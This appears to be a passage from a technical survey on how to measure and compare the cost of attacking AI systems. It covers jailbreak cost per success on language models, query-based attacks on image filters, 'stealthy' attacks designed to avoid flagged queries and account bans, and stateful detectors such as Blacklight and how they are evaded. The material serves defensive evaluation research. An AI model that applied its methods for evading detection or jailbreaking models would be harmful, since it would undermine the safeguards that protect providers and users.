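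In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to models that solve ordinary problems, and they state that it assumes attempts are independent. Attacks often violate this assumption, as the tests of agents showed. In the earlier example, only ten of the 100 requests could ever succeed and the average success rate was 1%, so at $0.02 per try the formula gives $2 per success. But a success costs $0.20 on the ten vulnerable requests, where 10% of tries work, and is impossible on the other 90. The $2 figure is accurate for someone who spreads tries evenly over all 100 requests and is happy with any success, but misleading for someone who wants the answer to one particular request.

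Even when every request eventually succeeds, a few can account for most of the spending. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) tested 40 models with an attack that continued until it worked. The median number of rounds was below ten for 31 of the models, but the hardest request took as many as 926 rounds on one model, and the mean was far above the median on nearly all of them. If nine requests cost $0.10 each and the tenth costs $9.10, the average is $1, though no request cost close to that.

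Some papers don't divide the cost by the success rate. *The Trojan Example* (2025) prices its attack on GPT-4o at less than 2 cents per jailbreak. That covers five rounds at $0.00368 each and a small initial charge, so it is the price of a full attempt. At a success rate of 80%, the price would be 2.3 cents per success, although an attacker who stopped at the first success wouldn't always pay for five rounds.

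When no attempt succeeds, the formula gives an infinite cost, which the evidence rarely justifies. After 1,000 failures at $0.02 each, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%, and so that a success costs more than about $6.67. Irregular recommends stating how much the tester spent before giving up, since failing after $2 is very different from failing after $10,000. Testers can also report the success rate at a fixed level of spending. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, compares both approaches for tests of ability and notes that the spending needed to reach a fixed score is finite only if the system can reach that score.

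### One attack budget on two models

Suppose an attacker makes 20,000 requests, each with the same 5,000-token opening, 500 new tokens and a 500-token reply. The attacker sends 110 million tokens and receives 10 million. Google charges $0.75 per million tokens sent to Gemini 3.8 Flash and $3.75 per million returned, and will double both prices on January 1, 2027.

Both companies offer two discounts. They halve the price of batched requests that don't need an immediate answer. They also charge much less for text that the system has recently processed and cached, such as the repeated opening. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. Anthropic's *Pricing* says customers can combine the two discounts. The table leaves out the small charges for storing the opening.

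| Discounts used | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,280 | $120 | $240 |
| Batch | $640 | $60 | $120 |
| Caching | $500 | $52.50 | $105 |
| Both | $250 | $26.25 | $52.50 |

On Fable 5.2, the same requests cost five times as much without the discounts as with them, so a dollar figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which discounts they used. Costs can differ even more between models. At the prices OpenAI listed for GPT-6 Luna in November 2026, the query budget would cost $16 without discounts.

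The bill could also be much higher than the price of the visible text. Google includes a model's reasoning in the output it charges for, so if a model reasons for 2,000 tokens and then refuses in 20, the attacker would pay for 2,020 output tokens.

Batch discounts suit attacks like Best-of-N better than adaptive ones, which have to wait for each batch. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows a similar trade-off for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same standard prices as Fable 5.2. Customers get 30% off for accepting a two-hour completion window and 40% off for an eight-hour one. At eight hours a round, an attack of 20 rounds could take almost a week. Attackers can instead pay double for faster answers, or triple for the fastest.

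These prices don't show which model is easier to attack. Suppose the 20,000 requests produced 20 successes on Fable 5.2 and 200 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without discounts, each success would cost $64 on Fable 5.2 and $0.60 on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a ratio of 107. The difference in success rates would account for a factor of 10, and the difference in list prices for a factor of 10.7.

*AI Security Leaderboard* publishes costs that allow a rough version of this calculation. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the organization behind the leaderboard, tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each model. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, defined as combinations that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. It found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated the cost of finding one at $58 and $278 respectively.

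Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks, but finding one was 4.8 times cheaper. The remaining difference presumably comes from token prices, the length of the replies and how many candidates reached the later, more expensive stages of testing. The $58 is the cost of a reusable method that works on most requests in a domain, so it can't be compared with the 2 cents in *The Trojan Example*, which is the cost of an attempt at a single answer.

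### When the price changes but the model doesn't

When Google doubles its prices in January, the fees for attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash will double too. Anyone who measures robustness in dollars would have to report that the model had become twice as robust, even though only the price had changed. A price cut has the opposite effect. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, so an attack on it would have to use 25% more tokens to cost the same.

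Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. To make this possible, researchers need to list input, output and cached tokens separately. They could also apply one price list to every model, but the result would not be what an attacker pays.

A ratio can remove the effect of price. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the success rate, then divides the result for a defended model by the result for the same model without the defense. If a success costs $0.50 without the defense and $5 with it, the ratio is 10, and it stays at 10 if the provider halves its prices. The ratio works well for judging a defense but doesn't show which of two undefended models is harder to attack.

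### Attackers who pay little or nothing

Some attackers pay no fees. Google offers free use of Gemini 3.8 Flash up to certain limits, and Anthropic gives new users a small amount of free credit. If an attacker uses a stolen account, its owner is billed. For these attackers, the expected fees per success are zero no matter how many attempts they need. A query count is more informative because usage limits may still apply.

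Fees can also be too small to matter. The 2 cents in *The Trojan Example* would pay for less than two seconds of someone's time at $50 an hour, and losing an account could easily cost more than all the tokens used in the attack.

FAR.AI's tests show how labor can replace queries. An experienced tester put together 500 combinations by hand, and 385 of them (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% for the random search. The expert would therefore need far fewer candidates, but an hour of expert work might cost as much as the $58 random search. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so FAR.AI treats the figures as a relative comparison for anyone who doesn't.

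### Why price still matters for a deployed system

These objections are strongest when the aim is to compare the models themselves. Attackers of a deployed system face its prices as well as its filters and rate limits, so if a provider ends free access, the system becomes harder for some of them to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that defenders should aim to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers, rather than to stop every attack. The paper measures cost in FLOPs, but attackers' budgets are in money, so a dollar figure makes it easier to judge who would be deterred.

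Irregular expects cost to matter most for attackers with limited resources who try many targets and need only occasional success. Many of them could afford $100 or even $1,000. A well-funded group that wants to break into one particular system would care more about succeeding within a few attempts.

An attacker who only wants an answer can also choose the cheapest source. Erol and colleagues calculate the lowest expected cost of a correct answer across all available models and a hired human expert. By the same reasoning, if Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally useful to an attacker, the relevant price in July 2026 was Grok's, $58. Making Gemini ten times as expensive to attack would have protected Gemini, but the attacker could still have used Grok for $58.

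## Does a query that raises an alarm cost more?

Providers charge the same for a token whether or not the request looks suspicious, but the other consequences of a query often depend on it. A social network will simply post a holiday photo, while repeated uploads of pornography can cost a user the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a plain query count misstates the cost of attacking such a system. They propose

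cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is a small base price that every query carries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the much larger extra price of each of those.

A query is flagged if the defended system classifies it as bad, even wrongly, and the system may act on it. For example, a photo of a puppy is flagged if the classifier mistakes it for nudity, but a nude photo that the classifier misses is not. The attacker starts with a picture that the system flags and wants a nearly identical one that it lets through.

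### How many queries get flagged

Debenedetti and colleagues counted flagged queries for several label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier. Few ImageNet photographs are objectionable, so they treated each photograph's correct class as forbidden. If the original shows a cat, every query that the classifier still labels "cat" counts as flagged. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to get the change in the photograph down to a set size.

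| Attack | How the size of the change was measured | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | All color values combined | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | All color values combined | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | All color values combined | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | All color values combined | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change to any color value | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
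| RayS | Largest change to any color value | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of every attack's queries were flagged. The attacks rank in the same order by total queries or by flagged queries, but the gaps between them differ. OPT, the 2018 attack by Cheng and colleagues that measures distances to the decision boundary, made more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack but only 1.3 times as many flagged ones.

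Counting only flagged queries also changes the exchange rate between score queries and label queries. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that score-based attacks typically start from the original input and stay on the flagged side until they succeed, so nearly all their queries are flagged. If 100 label queries achieve as much as one score query, but only half the label queries are flagged, the exchange rate is 50 flagged label queries per flagged score query.

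### Eggs and floors

An attacker can sometimes replace flagged queries with harmless ones. Debenedetti and colleagues explain this with the puzzle of finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. With plenty of eggs, the fastest method is to try the middle floor and keep halving the range. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

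Searching for the decision boundary is the same problem. The floors are the steps from an altered image, which the system lets through, to the original image, and a broken egg is a flagged query. The table uses the earlier example of a line divided into 1,000 segments.

| Search | Most queries needed | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | about 5 |
| Three passes, each with smaller steps | 27 | at most 3 |
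| Two passes | 62 | at most 2 |
| One pass | 999 | at most 1 |

The totals for the last three searches match those of the batched searches described earlier, but batching would raise too many alarms here. If an attacker sent all 999 queries together, about half would raise alarms. To raise only one, the attacker has to send the queries one at a time and stop at the first alarm, which can take 999 rounds.

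The binary search yields about two bits per flagged query, and the single pass yields about ten. But the single pass works only for measuring a distance. Many attacks check whether a particular point is across the boundary, and about half of those checks get flagged. HopSkipJump uses 93% of its queries for such checks, while OPT uses 98% of its queries to measure distances. OPT could therefore benefit most from the single pass, even though it needs the most queries.

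The "stealthy" versions of attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues built made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals, but more unflagged ones. Stealthy RayS made only 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries as the original, while the stealthy attacks that minimize the combined change to all color values made 350 to 1,400 times as many.

### When the trade pays off

The published figures are enough to calculate a break-even price ratio, the value of c_flagged/c₀ at which the original attack and its stealthy version cost the same:

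break-even ratio = additional total queries / flagged queries avoided

Stealthy HopSkipJump made about 611 flagged queries, 1.56 times fewer than the original's 953. It made about 1,419 times as many unflagged queries, which brought its total to 1.13 million. Avoiding 342 flagged queries therefore takes 1.13 million additional queries, so the attacker breaks even if a flagged query costs about 3,300 times the base price.

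| Original attack | Stealthy attack | Flagged queries | Total queries | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | 953 → 611 | 1,752 → 1.13 million | 3,300 |
| OPT | OPT | 4,975 → 686 | 9,731 → 1.67 million | 390 |
| HopSkipJump | OPT | 953 → 686 | 1,752 → 1.67 million | 6,300 |
| RayS | RayS | 244 → 103 | 328 → 390 | 0.4 |

Stealthy OPT looks much better than the original OPT, but an attacker would have no reason to use the original when HopSkipJump is available. Stealthy OPT's break-even ratio is 16 times as high against HopSkipJump as against the original. The stealthy version of RayS is worth using at almost any ratio. A two-pass version even made fewer queries of both kinds than the original RayS, because it also stops measuring a distance once that distance has improved enough.

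One published result casts some doubt on the high ratios. In the paper's table, a two-pass version of Sign-OPT made 1.77 times fewer flagged queries than the original, or about 863. That is fewer than HopSkipJump's 953 and would put the break-even ratio near 60. But according to the text, no two-pass version beat HopSkipJump on flagged queries, so either the table or the text must be wrong.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the real ratio between the cost of a flagged query and an unflagged one from what two platforms had published by October 2023. Meta restricted an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, with stronger measures after that. Its users could upload 1,000 photos to a single album. X, formerly Twitter, allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which Debenedetti and colleagues guessed meant five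 to ten. They concluded that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

HopSkipJump's break-even ratio falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the estimate whether its stealthy version is worthwhile. The range may also be too high. At 2,400 posts a day and seven violations per account, one day of posting gives a ratio of about 340. At that rate, reaching 1,000 takes three days and 10,000 takes 29, but Debenedetti and colleagues assume that an attack should last at most a few days.

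They also tested RayS on a commercial nudity detector, which flagged 172 of the original attack's 225 queries and 79 of the stealthy version's 311. If a platform with a policy like Meta's used that detector, and the attacker gave up each account after seven violations, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the stealthy one 12. But the company that sells the detector expects customers to send it nudity and charges the same for every image, so the original attack is cheaper for someone who queries the detector directly. Which attack is better can therefore depend on where the owner deploys the classifier.

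### Attacks for any price ratio

Ordinary label-only attacks treat all queries as equally expensive, while the stealthy versions treat unflagged queries as practically free. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, developed attacks for the prices in between. They set the price of an unflagged query at 1 and the full price of a flagged query at c*. (Since c* includes the base price, it is one more than the ratio used above.)

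Salmani and colleagues' search resembles binary search, but instead of halving the remaining stretch, it divides it in the proportion 1 to c*, measured from the harmless end. If c* is 9, each query has a 10% chance of being flagged and costs 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 on average. It also yields less information than a query in the middle, so locating one segment among 1,000 takes about 21 queries instead of 10. The total cost is about 38, compared with 50 for binary search. With a c* of 1,000, they found that binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their method.

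They also found a way to make the checks in attacks like HopSkipJump get flagged less often, which Debenedetti and colleagues had thought would be hard. They moved the test points toward the harmless side and gave the rarer flagged answers more weight.

Salmani and colleagues measured how small a change each attack could achieve within a fixed budget. The table shows their median results on 500 ImageNet photographs for the network ViT-B/32. Each arrow points from the original attack's result to the adapted attack's, and smaller is better.

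| Attack | c* = 2, budget 10,000 | c* = 100, budget 150,000 | c* = 1,000, budget 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 2.9 → 2.4 | 5.13 → 3.68 | 16.12 → 6.35 |
| HopSkipJump | 18.3 → 2.7 | 4.21 → 2.06 | 22.46 → 10.74 |
| GeoDA | 2.7 → 1.9 | 3.97 → 2.03 | 9.83 → 4.35 |
| CGBA | 1.6 → 1.5 | 2.13 → 1.42 | 9.67 → 5.61 |

For three of the four attacks, the adaptation helps more as the cost of a flagged query rises, as expected. HopSkipJump's improvement at c* = 2 is too large to be explained by the higher cost of flagged queries. When half the queries are flagged, the average query costs 1.5, so avoiding every flag would reduce the total cost by only a third. The adaptation must have helped HopSkipJump on this network for some other reason, which may also explain part of its gain at higher values of c*.

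The cost ratio c* also greatly affects how robust the classifier appears. With a budget of 15,000 and c* = 2, the original CGBA reduced the median change to 1.4. With the same budget and c* = 1,000, the attacker could make at most 15 flagged queries, and none of the attacks made real progress.

On another network, all four adapted attacks did better than stealthy HopSkipJump at c* = 10,000 and 100,000, and even when only flagged queries counted. The break-even ratios above therefore depend on the attacks of 2023. With the newer methods, avoiding flagged queries could be worthwhile at a much lower price ratio.

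### Where adding up prices fails

Both cost formulas add up a price for each query, but the number of accounts an attacker needs can't be calculated that way. Salmani and colleagues consider a platform that allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after ten violations. A stealthy attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones would lose 10 accounts to suspension. The unflagged queries would take about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one whenever an account reached its daily limit. Since the same accounts can make both kinds of query, the attacker needs roughly the larger of the two numbers, not their sum.

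The time available can determine which attack needs more accounts. Under these rules, the original HopSkipJump attack would lose 96 accounts to suspensions because of its 953 flagged queries. The stealthy version would lose only 62, but it would need 158 to post its 1.13 million images in three days. It would need fewer accounts than the original only if the attack lasted about five days or more.

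If each query independently carries a 0.1% chance of a ban, an account survives n queries with probability 0.999ⁿ.

| Queries | Share of accounts banned |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 328 (RayS) | 28% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,752 (HopSkipJump) | 83% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Half of the accounts are banned after about 693 queries. The cost to the attacker depends on whether they can continue from another account. If they can, an attack of 10,000 queries loses about ten accounts on average, and adding up a price per query works well. If a ban ends the attack, perhaps because the attacker has only one verified business account, the chance of completing 10,000 queries is about 1 in 22,000. Multiplying 10,000 queries by a price per query would not account for that risk of failure.

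By the same arithmetic, if a flagged query carries a 0.1% risk of a ban, stealthy HopSkipJump is safer than the original only if an unflagged query carries a risk below about 1 in 3.3 million, which is too small for anyone outside the platform to measure.

The risk may not be constant under real policies either. Under the Meta policy that Debenedetti and colleagues describe, the first six violations did not restrict a user's posting, and the seventh restricted it for a day. An average penalty per violation hides this jump, which matters most to an attacker who needs only a few flagged queries.

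### Detectors that compare queries

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, object that even the stealthy attacks are not very stealthy, because a few hundred bad queries are more than enough to alert a defender. They also argue that researchers usually let attackers probe a model as though no one were monitoring the queries. In their experiment, the Square Attack needed an average of 63 queries to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. They then added three simple detectors, one at a time, each comparing new queries with the last 50. The detectors caught the attack in 66 to 83 of 100 trials, after an average of 17 to 22 queries.

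One of the three was Blacklight (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), which exploits the fact that attacks send many nearly identical images. It reduces each image to a short fingerprint that barely changes when the image does, then looks for matches among earlier queries from all accounts. In their tests, it detected most attacks after two to six queries. The Boundary Attack, which starts from a different image, took just under 40 on average. Li, Shan and colleagues assume that attackers have many accounts and will switch when they lose one, so Blacklight can also reject each suspicious query, in which case the attacker keeps the account but gets no answer.

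With such a detector, a query has no fixed cost, because its risk of raising an alarm depends on the queries before it. The same photograph may go unnoticed if it is the first of its kind but raise an alarm if it is the sixth near-copy. If the alarm always came at the sixth, the risk would be zero for each of the first five queries and 100% for the sixth. A constant risk of 0.1% per query would instead give about a 0.6% chance of an alarm over six queries.

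The egg-dropping trade can also make an attack easier to detect. In a single-pass search, the classifier flags at most one query, but the attacker may send hundreds of nearly identical images, which Blacklight is designed to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out such detectors. They chose to study the more basic practice of banning users who send too much bad content, which they think any security-critical system is likely to follow.

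How severely a provider can punish an alarm depends on how often the detector raises false ones. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 landmark photographs and 4,890 voice commands, and it raised no false alarms. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) got very different results in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* when they mixed frames from fixed cameras into the ordinary images. Such frames look much alike even when nobody is attacking.

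| Detector | Attack queries detected, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Harmless queries flagged, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% and 91% | 31% and 42% |
| Blacklight, retuned | 67% and 54% | 0% and 0% |
| The new detector of Lee and colleagues | 100% and 100% | 0% and 6% |

A provider that receives a lot of camera footage could hardly ban people over a single Blacklight alarm at the recommended settings. The new detector has a second stage, which checks whether the classifier's scores for a group of similar images show a pattern over time. An attack tends to push the score steadily in one direction, while the scores for camera frames should show no such trend. The provider can run this test even if customers see only labels, because it has the scores itself.

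The extra evidence takes longer to gather. On average, the new detector identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The test included only the first 50 queries of each attack, so it doesn't show how the detector would perform over more queries.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, go further and judge the whole sequence of queries. Their detector links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network, since an attack spreads out from one image and then advances to the next. They assume that switching accounts costs the attacker practically nothing, which would make the number of lost accounts a poor measure of cost. They report that the detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless queries. At a million harmless queries a day, that would be 400 false alarms, so a provider might wait for more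 than one alarm before closing an account.

Ali, Azad and colleagues report in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that researchers have since evaded some of these detectors, including recent ones.

### Is the number of calls a fair measure of exposure?

Jailbreak studies often count calls to the target model on the grounds that each call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. The total is a reasonable guide to the risk of detection for attacks not designed to be stealthy. In the ImageNet measurements, attacks with fewer queries also had fewer flagged queries. But stealthy HopSkipJump made almost 650 times as many queries as the original while reducing flagged queries by 36%. Whether this made it easier to detect depends on whether the defender looks at bad content, volume or similarity.

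Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both the total number of queries and the number flagged, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each kind. This is easy with a content filter that openly accepts or rejects each image. With a language model, the attacker may not know which queries were flagged, because the model can refuse a request without raising an alarm, and a provider can answer a request normally while marking it for review. In that case, only the provider can supply the number of flagged queries.

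Two attacks that make the same number of calls can also differ in how likely they are to be detected. Best-of-N sends many near-identical prompts, which may be more likely to raise an alarm than the same number of unrelated requests.

True ban probabilities are seldom public because, as Debenedetti and colleagues note, platforms disclose few details of their filtering systems. Published rules such as Meta's list the penalties for a given number of violations, but not how many bad uploads go unnoticed or how often the platform links a new account to an old one. An outside researcher can therefore calculate the risk only for assumed probabilities, such as the 0.1% used here. A provider could measure the risk directly by attacking its own system with the monitoring switched on. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest counting the flagged queries an attack makes before it succeeds, a figure that defenders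 could publish without revealing their ban rates.

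## How can two models behind different interfaces be compared?

Suppose two companies each offer an image filter. Model A returns full scores, and model B returns only a label. A tester attacks both as deployed, altering the same 100 forbidden images until each filter accepts a version of every image. The attack on A takes an average of 2,000 queries per image, 1,500 of them flagged. The attack on B takes an average of 10,000, 500 of them flagged. The tester then obtains copies of both models and swaps their interfaces in a laboratory.

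| | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2,000 (as deployed) | 40,000 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 10,000 (as deployed) |

All these numbers are invented. A takes twice as many queries to attack as B when both return scores, and four times as many when both return labels. B's count as deployed is five times A's because of its interface, so someone who saw only the deployed counts would wrongly conclude that B is the harder model to attack.

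### Testing both models through the same interface

When two models are attacked through the same interface, they return the same kind of answer. Any remaining difference in the results then comes from the models, provided that the images, the attacker's goal and the allowed changes to the images are also the same. Suya and colleagues criticize two earlier surveys for drawing conclusions from published results that came from incompatible settings.

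An outsider can do half of this test without the companies' help. Anyone who receives A's scores can ignore them and run a label-only attack, which takes 40,000 queries on A compared with 10,000 on B. The other half requires B's scores, which only B's owner can provide.

The ranking can depend on which interface the tester chooses. If A had needed only 8,000 queries with labels, it would have been harder to attack than B when both returned scores, but easier when both returned only labels. A defense that distorts the scores but never changes the label could cause this reversal. The tester would then have to report both results, because neither model would be harder to attack under both interfaces.

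A test can also be weak even when both models share an interface. Researchers have developed few attacks for interfaces that return top-k scores, so two models tested only with those attacks might both look more robust than they are.

This test ranks the models, not the deployed services. If an attacker can get past the deployed A in 2,000 queries, it doesn't help the defender that the attack would have taken 40,000 if A returned only labels.

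### Calculating one interface from the other

A tester who can't swap the interfaces can sometimes rank the models using only the query counts measured through their deployed interfaces. If c label queries can reconstruct one set of scores, attacking a model with labels takes at least as many queries as attacking it with scores, and at most c times as many.

For A, the tester knows the count with scores, 2,000. For B, the tester knows only the count with labels. There are three possibilities:

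- If B takes fewer than 2,000 label queries, it would take fewer than 2,000 with scores too. A would need at least 2,000 with labels, so A is harder to attack through either interface.
- If B takes more than 2,000 × c label queries, it would take more than 2,000 with scores. A would need at most 2,000 × c with labels, so B is harder to attack through either interface.
- If B's count lies between those limits, the tester can't tell.

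The label-only attack of 2018 used 50 labels to reconstruct each score. With c = 50, the undecided range runs from 2,000 to 100,000, which includes B's 10,000 queries. A more efficient reconstruction would narrow the range, but not enough to exclude B's count. If the laboratory counts are the lowest possible, c must be at least 20, because A needs 20 times as many queries with labels as with scores, so the range would still extend to at least 40,000.

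This method works only when the deployed counts are far apart. If B had taken 500,000 label queries, the tester could have ranked it above A without a laboratory. Even then, the limits assume that the attacks are the best possible and the reconstructed scores are accurate enough to replace the real ones.

### When the laboratory copy is easier to attack

Laboratory conditions can change the query count for reasons unrelated to whether a model returns scores or labels. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström found in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) that attacks on image classifiers are less effective against cloud services than research papers suggest. An earlier version of their paper, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), describes several common mistakes in laboratory tests.

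- Customers often send compressed JPEG files, and the compression can erase part of the attacker's changes. Laboratory attacks often alter the uncompressed picture instead.
- The service resizes each picture before the model sees it. Some laboratory attacks make their changes after this step, which assumes that the attacker knows the model's input size. It also leaves fewer values to search. A photograph of 1,200 by 900 pixels has over 21 times as many color values as one of 224 by 224.
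- Services reject color values below 0 or above 255, but an attack called Bandits sends such values while it estimates the gradient.

Wu and colleagues put three standard classifiers behind their own cloud service, DeepAPI, and attacked 1,000 images with up to 1,000 queries each. The Square Attack and Bandits did worse against the service than against local copies. A simpler attack, SimBA, succeeded on only about 5% of images in either setting. Its average number of queries hardly changed, but that average is not very informative because most runs in both settings failed and used all 1,000 queries. The experiment measures how the service's extra processing affects an attack, but not how well a commercial classifier would resist one.

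They also timed real services. A local model on a graphics card can answer over 100 queries a second, so 1,000 queries take less than ten seconds. The table shows how long 1,000 queries would take at the speeds they measured.

| Service | One query at a time | 50 rounds of 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 7.4 minutes | 56 seconds |
| DeepAPI | 9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Imagga | 28 minutes | 18 minutes |

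Sending 20 queries together made the attack about eight times faster on Google Cloud Vision but only 1.5 times faster on Imagga. Attacks on two services can therefore use the same number of queries and rounds but take very different amounts of time.

In the example, the tester should keep the compression and resizing in the laboratory and change only whether the model returns scores or labels. The tester can check the copies by first attacking each one through its original interface. If attacking A's copy with scores took 1,200 queries instead of 2,000, something besides the interface would have changed, and the count of 40,000 with labels would probably be too low as well.

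### Ranking only when every cost agrees

An evaluator comparing deployed systems can list several costs of attacking each one and rank the systems only when every cost puts them in the same order. Swapping interfaces doesn't help with this comparison, because the interfaces are part of the systems being compared.

*Fair ASR* defines one attack as dominating another if it needs no more target calls and no more attacker calls, and fewer of at least one. The same rule can be applied to models, so that model X costs more to attack than model Y if an attacker needs at least as much of every resource for X, and more of at least one. This ranking holds whatever the resources cost.

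The rule doesn't rank A and B as deployed, because attacking B takes more queries in total but attacking A takes more flagged ones. If the attack on B had made 1,600 flagged queries instead of 500, it would have exceeded the attack on A on both counts, and the evaluator could have ranked B as costlier to attack without knowing any prices.

Each cost added to a comparison makes it less likely to produce a ranking. *Fair ASR* counted only two kinds of call, yet found that no attack driven by a language model was best on both at every success rate it considered.

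Even without a ranking, the two counts show which attackers each system would stop. An attacker who has a quota of 5,000 queries and doesn't care about being flagged can get past A but not B. If the platform closes each account after seven flagged queries, an attacker with 100 accounts and no limit on total queries can make 700 flagged queries, which is enough to get past B but not A.

### How other security fields keep costs apart

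Cryptographers have long measured attacks by more than one cost. Biryukov and Shamir, in *Cryptanalytic Time/Memory/Data Tradeoffs for Stream Ciphers*, keep three apart in an attack on stream ciphers, which encrypt a message by combining it with a long stream of random-looking bits:

T × M² × D² = N²

T is the attacker's computing time, M is memory, D is the amount of cipher output the attacker has collected, and N is the number of internal states the cipher could be in. Suppose N is 10¹² and T is 10⁸. The formula then gives a memory of 10⁸ with one unit of data and 10⁵ with 1,000 units. The attacker can buy more memory but has to get the data from the victim, so using a thousandth of the memory may or may not be worth the extra data. The formula also leaves out the preparation, which takes about N/D steps. With 1,000 units of data, that is 10⁹ steps, ten times as many as the attack itself,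 but the attacker can reuse the results.

NIST limited queries separately from computation when it invited proposals for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Under its *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, an attacker may obtain up to 2⁶⁴ decryptions of messages of their choice, though NIST may also consider attacks that use more. To meet the lowest of five security categories, a system must take about as much computation to break as finding a 128-bit key by trying every possibility, which NIST estimates at 2¹⁴³ operations on an ordinary computer. Attackers can do those operations on their own machines, but they need someone with the secret key to decrypt messages for them.

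NIST also assumes a limit on how many quantum operations an attacker can perform in sequence, because very long calculations are hard to run. It estimates that finding the 128-bit key takes 2¹⁰⁶ quantum operations if 2⁶⁴ can run in sequence, but 2¹³⁰ if only 2⁴⁰ can. This trade-off between total and sequential operations resembles the one between queries and rounds.

NIST combines these measures using a rule similar to the one for ranking A and B. A system qualifies for a category only if every attack reaches the threshold on all the measures of computation that NIST considers relevant. NIST chose five broad categories instead of exact scores because it expected large uncertainties about future attacks and quantum computers.

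Different kinds of query can also have separate limits. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther et al., 2026), a draft guide for internet protocols, covers encryption methods that both hide a message and reveal whether anyone has altered it. It counts the messages encrypted with a key separately from an attacker's attempts to forge a message. The table shows two of its examples, which keep the attacker's chance of success below about one in 10¹⁵.

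| Method | Messages encrypted | Forgery attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | 6 billion | 18 quintillion |
| AES-CCM-8 | 1.4 billion | 8,192 |

The methods differ by a factor of about four in the first column and about two quadrillion in the second. AES-CCM-8 attaches a shorter code for detecting changes, which makes forgeries easier to guess but does little to help an attacker read messages. A combined limit would have to be close to 8,192 to be safe, even for someone who only encrypts messages. Günther and colleagues treat the attacker's offline computation as a third quantity, because an attacker can search for the key without sending the system anything.

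Their guide does allow for a single target. An overall risk can be set for an application and divided between the two kinds of attack, equally or otherwise. Because the counts are separate, the division can vary by application.

Passwords show why a larger number doesn't always mean better protection. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014), in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, distinguish between online guessing, where the attacker tries passwords on the website itself, and offline guessing, where the attacker has stolen the file of scrambled passwords and tests guesses on their own hardware. In a later article, *Pushing on String*, they estimate that an online attacker can make at most about a million guesses per account, while a serious offline attacker can make at least 10¹⁴. (The hardware they describe would manage only about 10¹³, but their argument doesn't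 depend on the exact figure.)

A password that survives 10⁷ guesses therefore offers the same protection as one that survives 10¹², because both withstand online guessing and fall to offline guessing. The defenses differ too, since a website can limit login attempts but not guesses made on someone else's computer.

The same reasoning applies to models A and B. If every likely attacker can make 100,000 queries and doesn't mind being flagged, the difference between 2,000 and 10,000 queries doesn't protect anyone. If someone steals the weights of either model, the deployed counts no longer matter, because no one can limit or flag queries to the thief's own copy.

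### Pricing the costs for a stated attacker

To rank A and B as deployed, an evaluator has to choose an attacker and estimate what that attacker pays. With the base price c₀ and the surcharge c_flagged from the formula of Debenedetti and colleagues, the costs are:

cost of A = 2,000 c₀ + 1,500 c_flagged

cost of B = 10,000 c₀ + 500 c_flagged

B takes 8,000 more queries than A in total but 1,000 fewer flagged ones. The costs are equal when 1,000 c_flagged = 8,000 c₀, so the ranking reverses when the surcharge passes 8 times the base price. The table uses a base price of 1.

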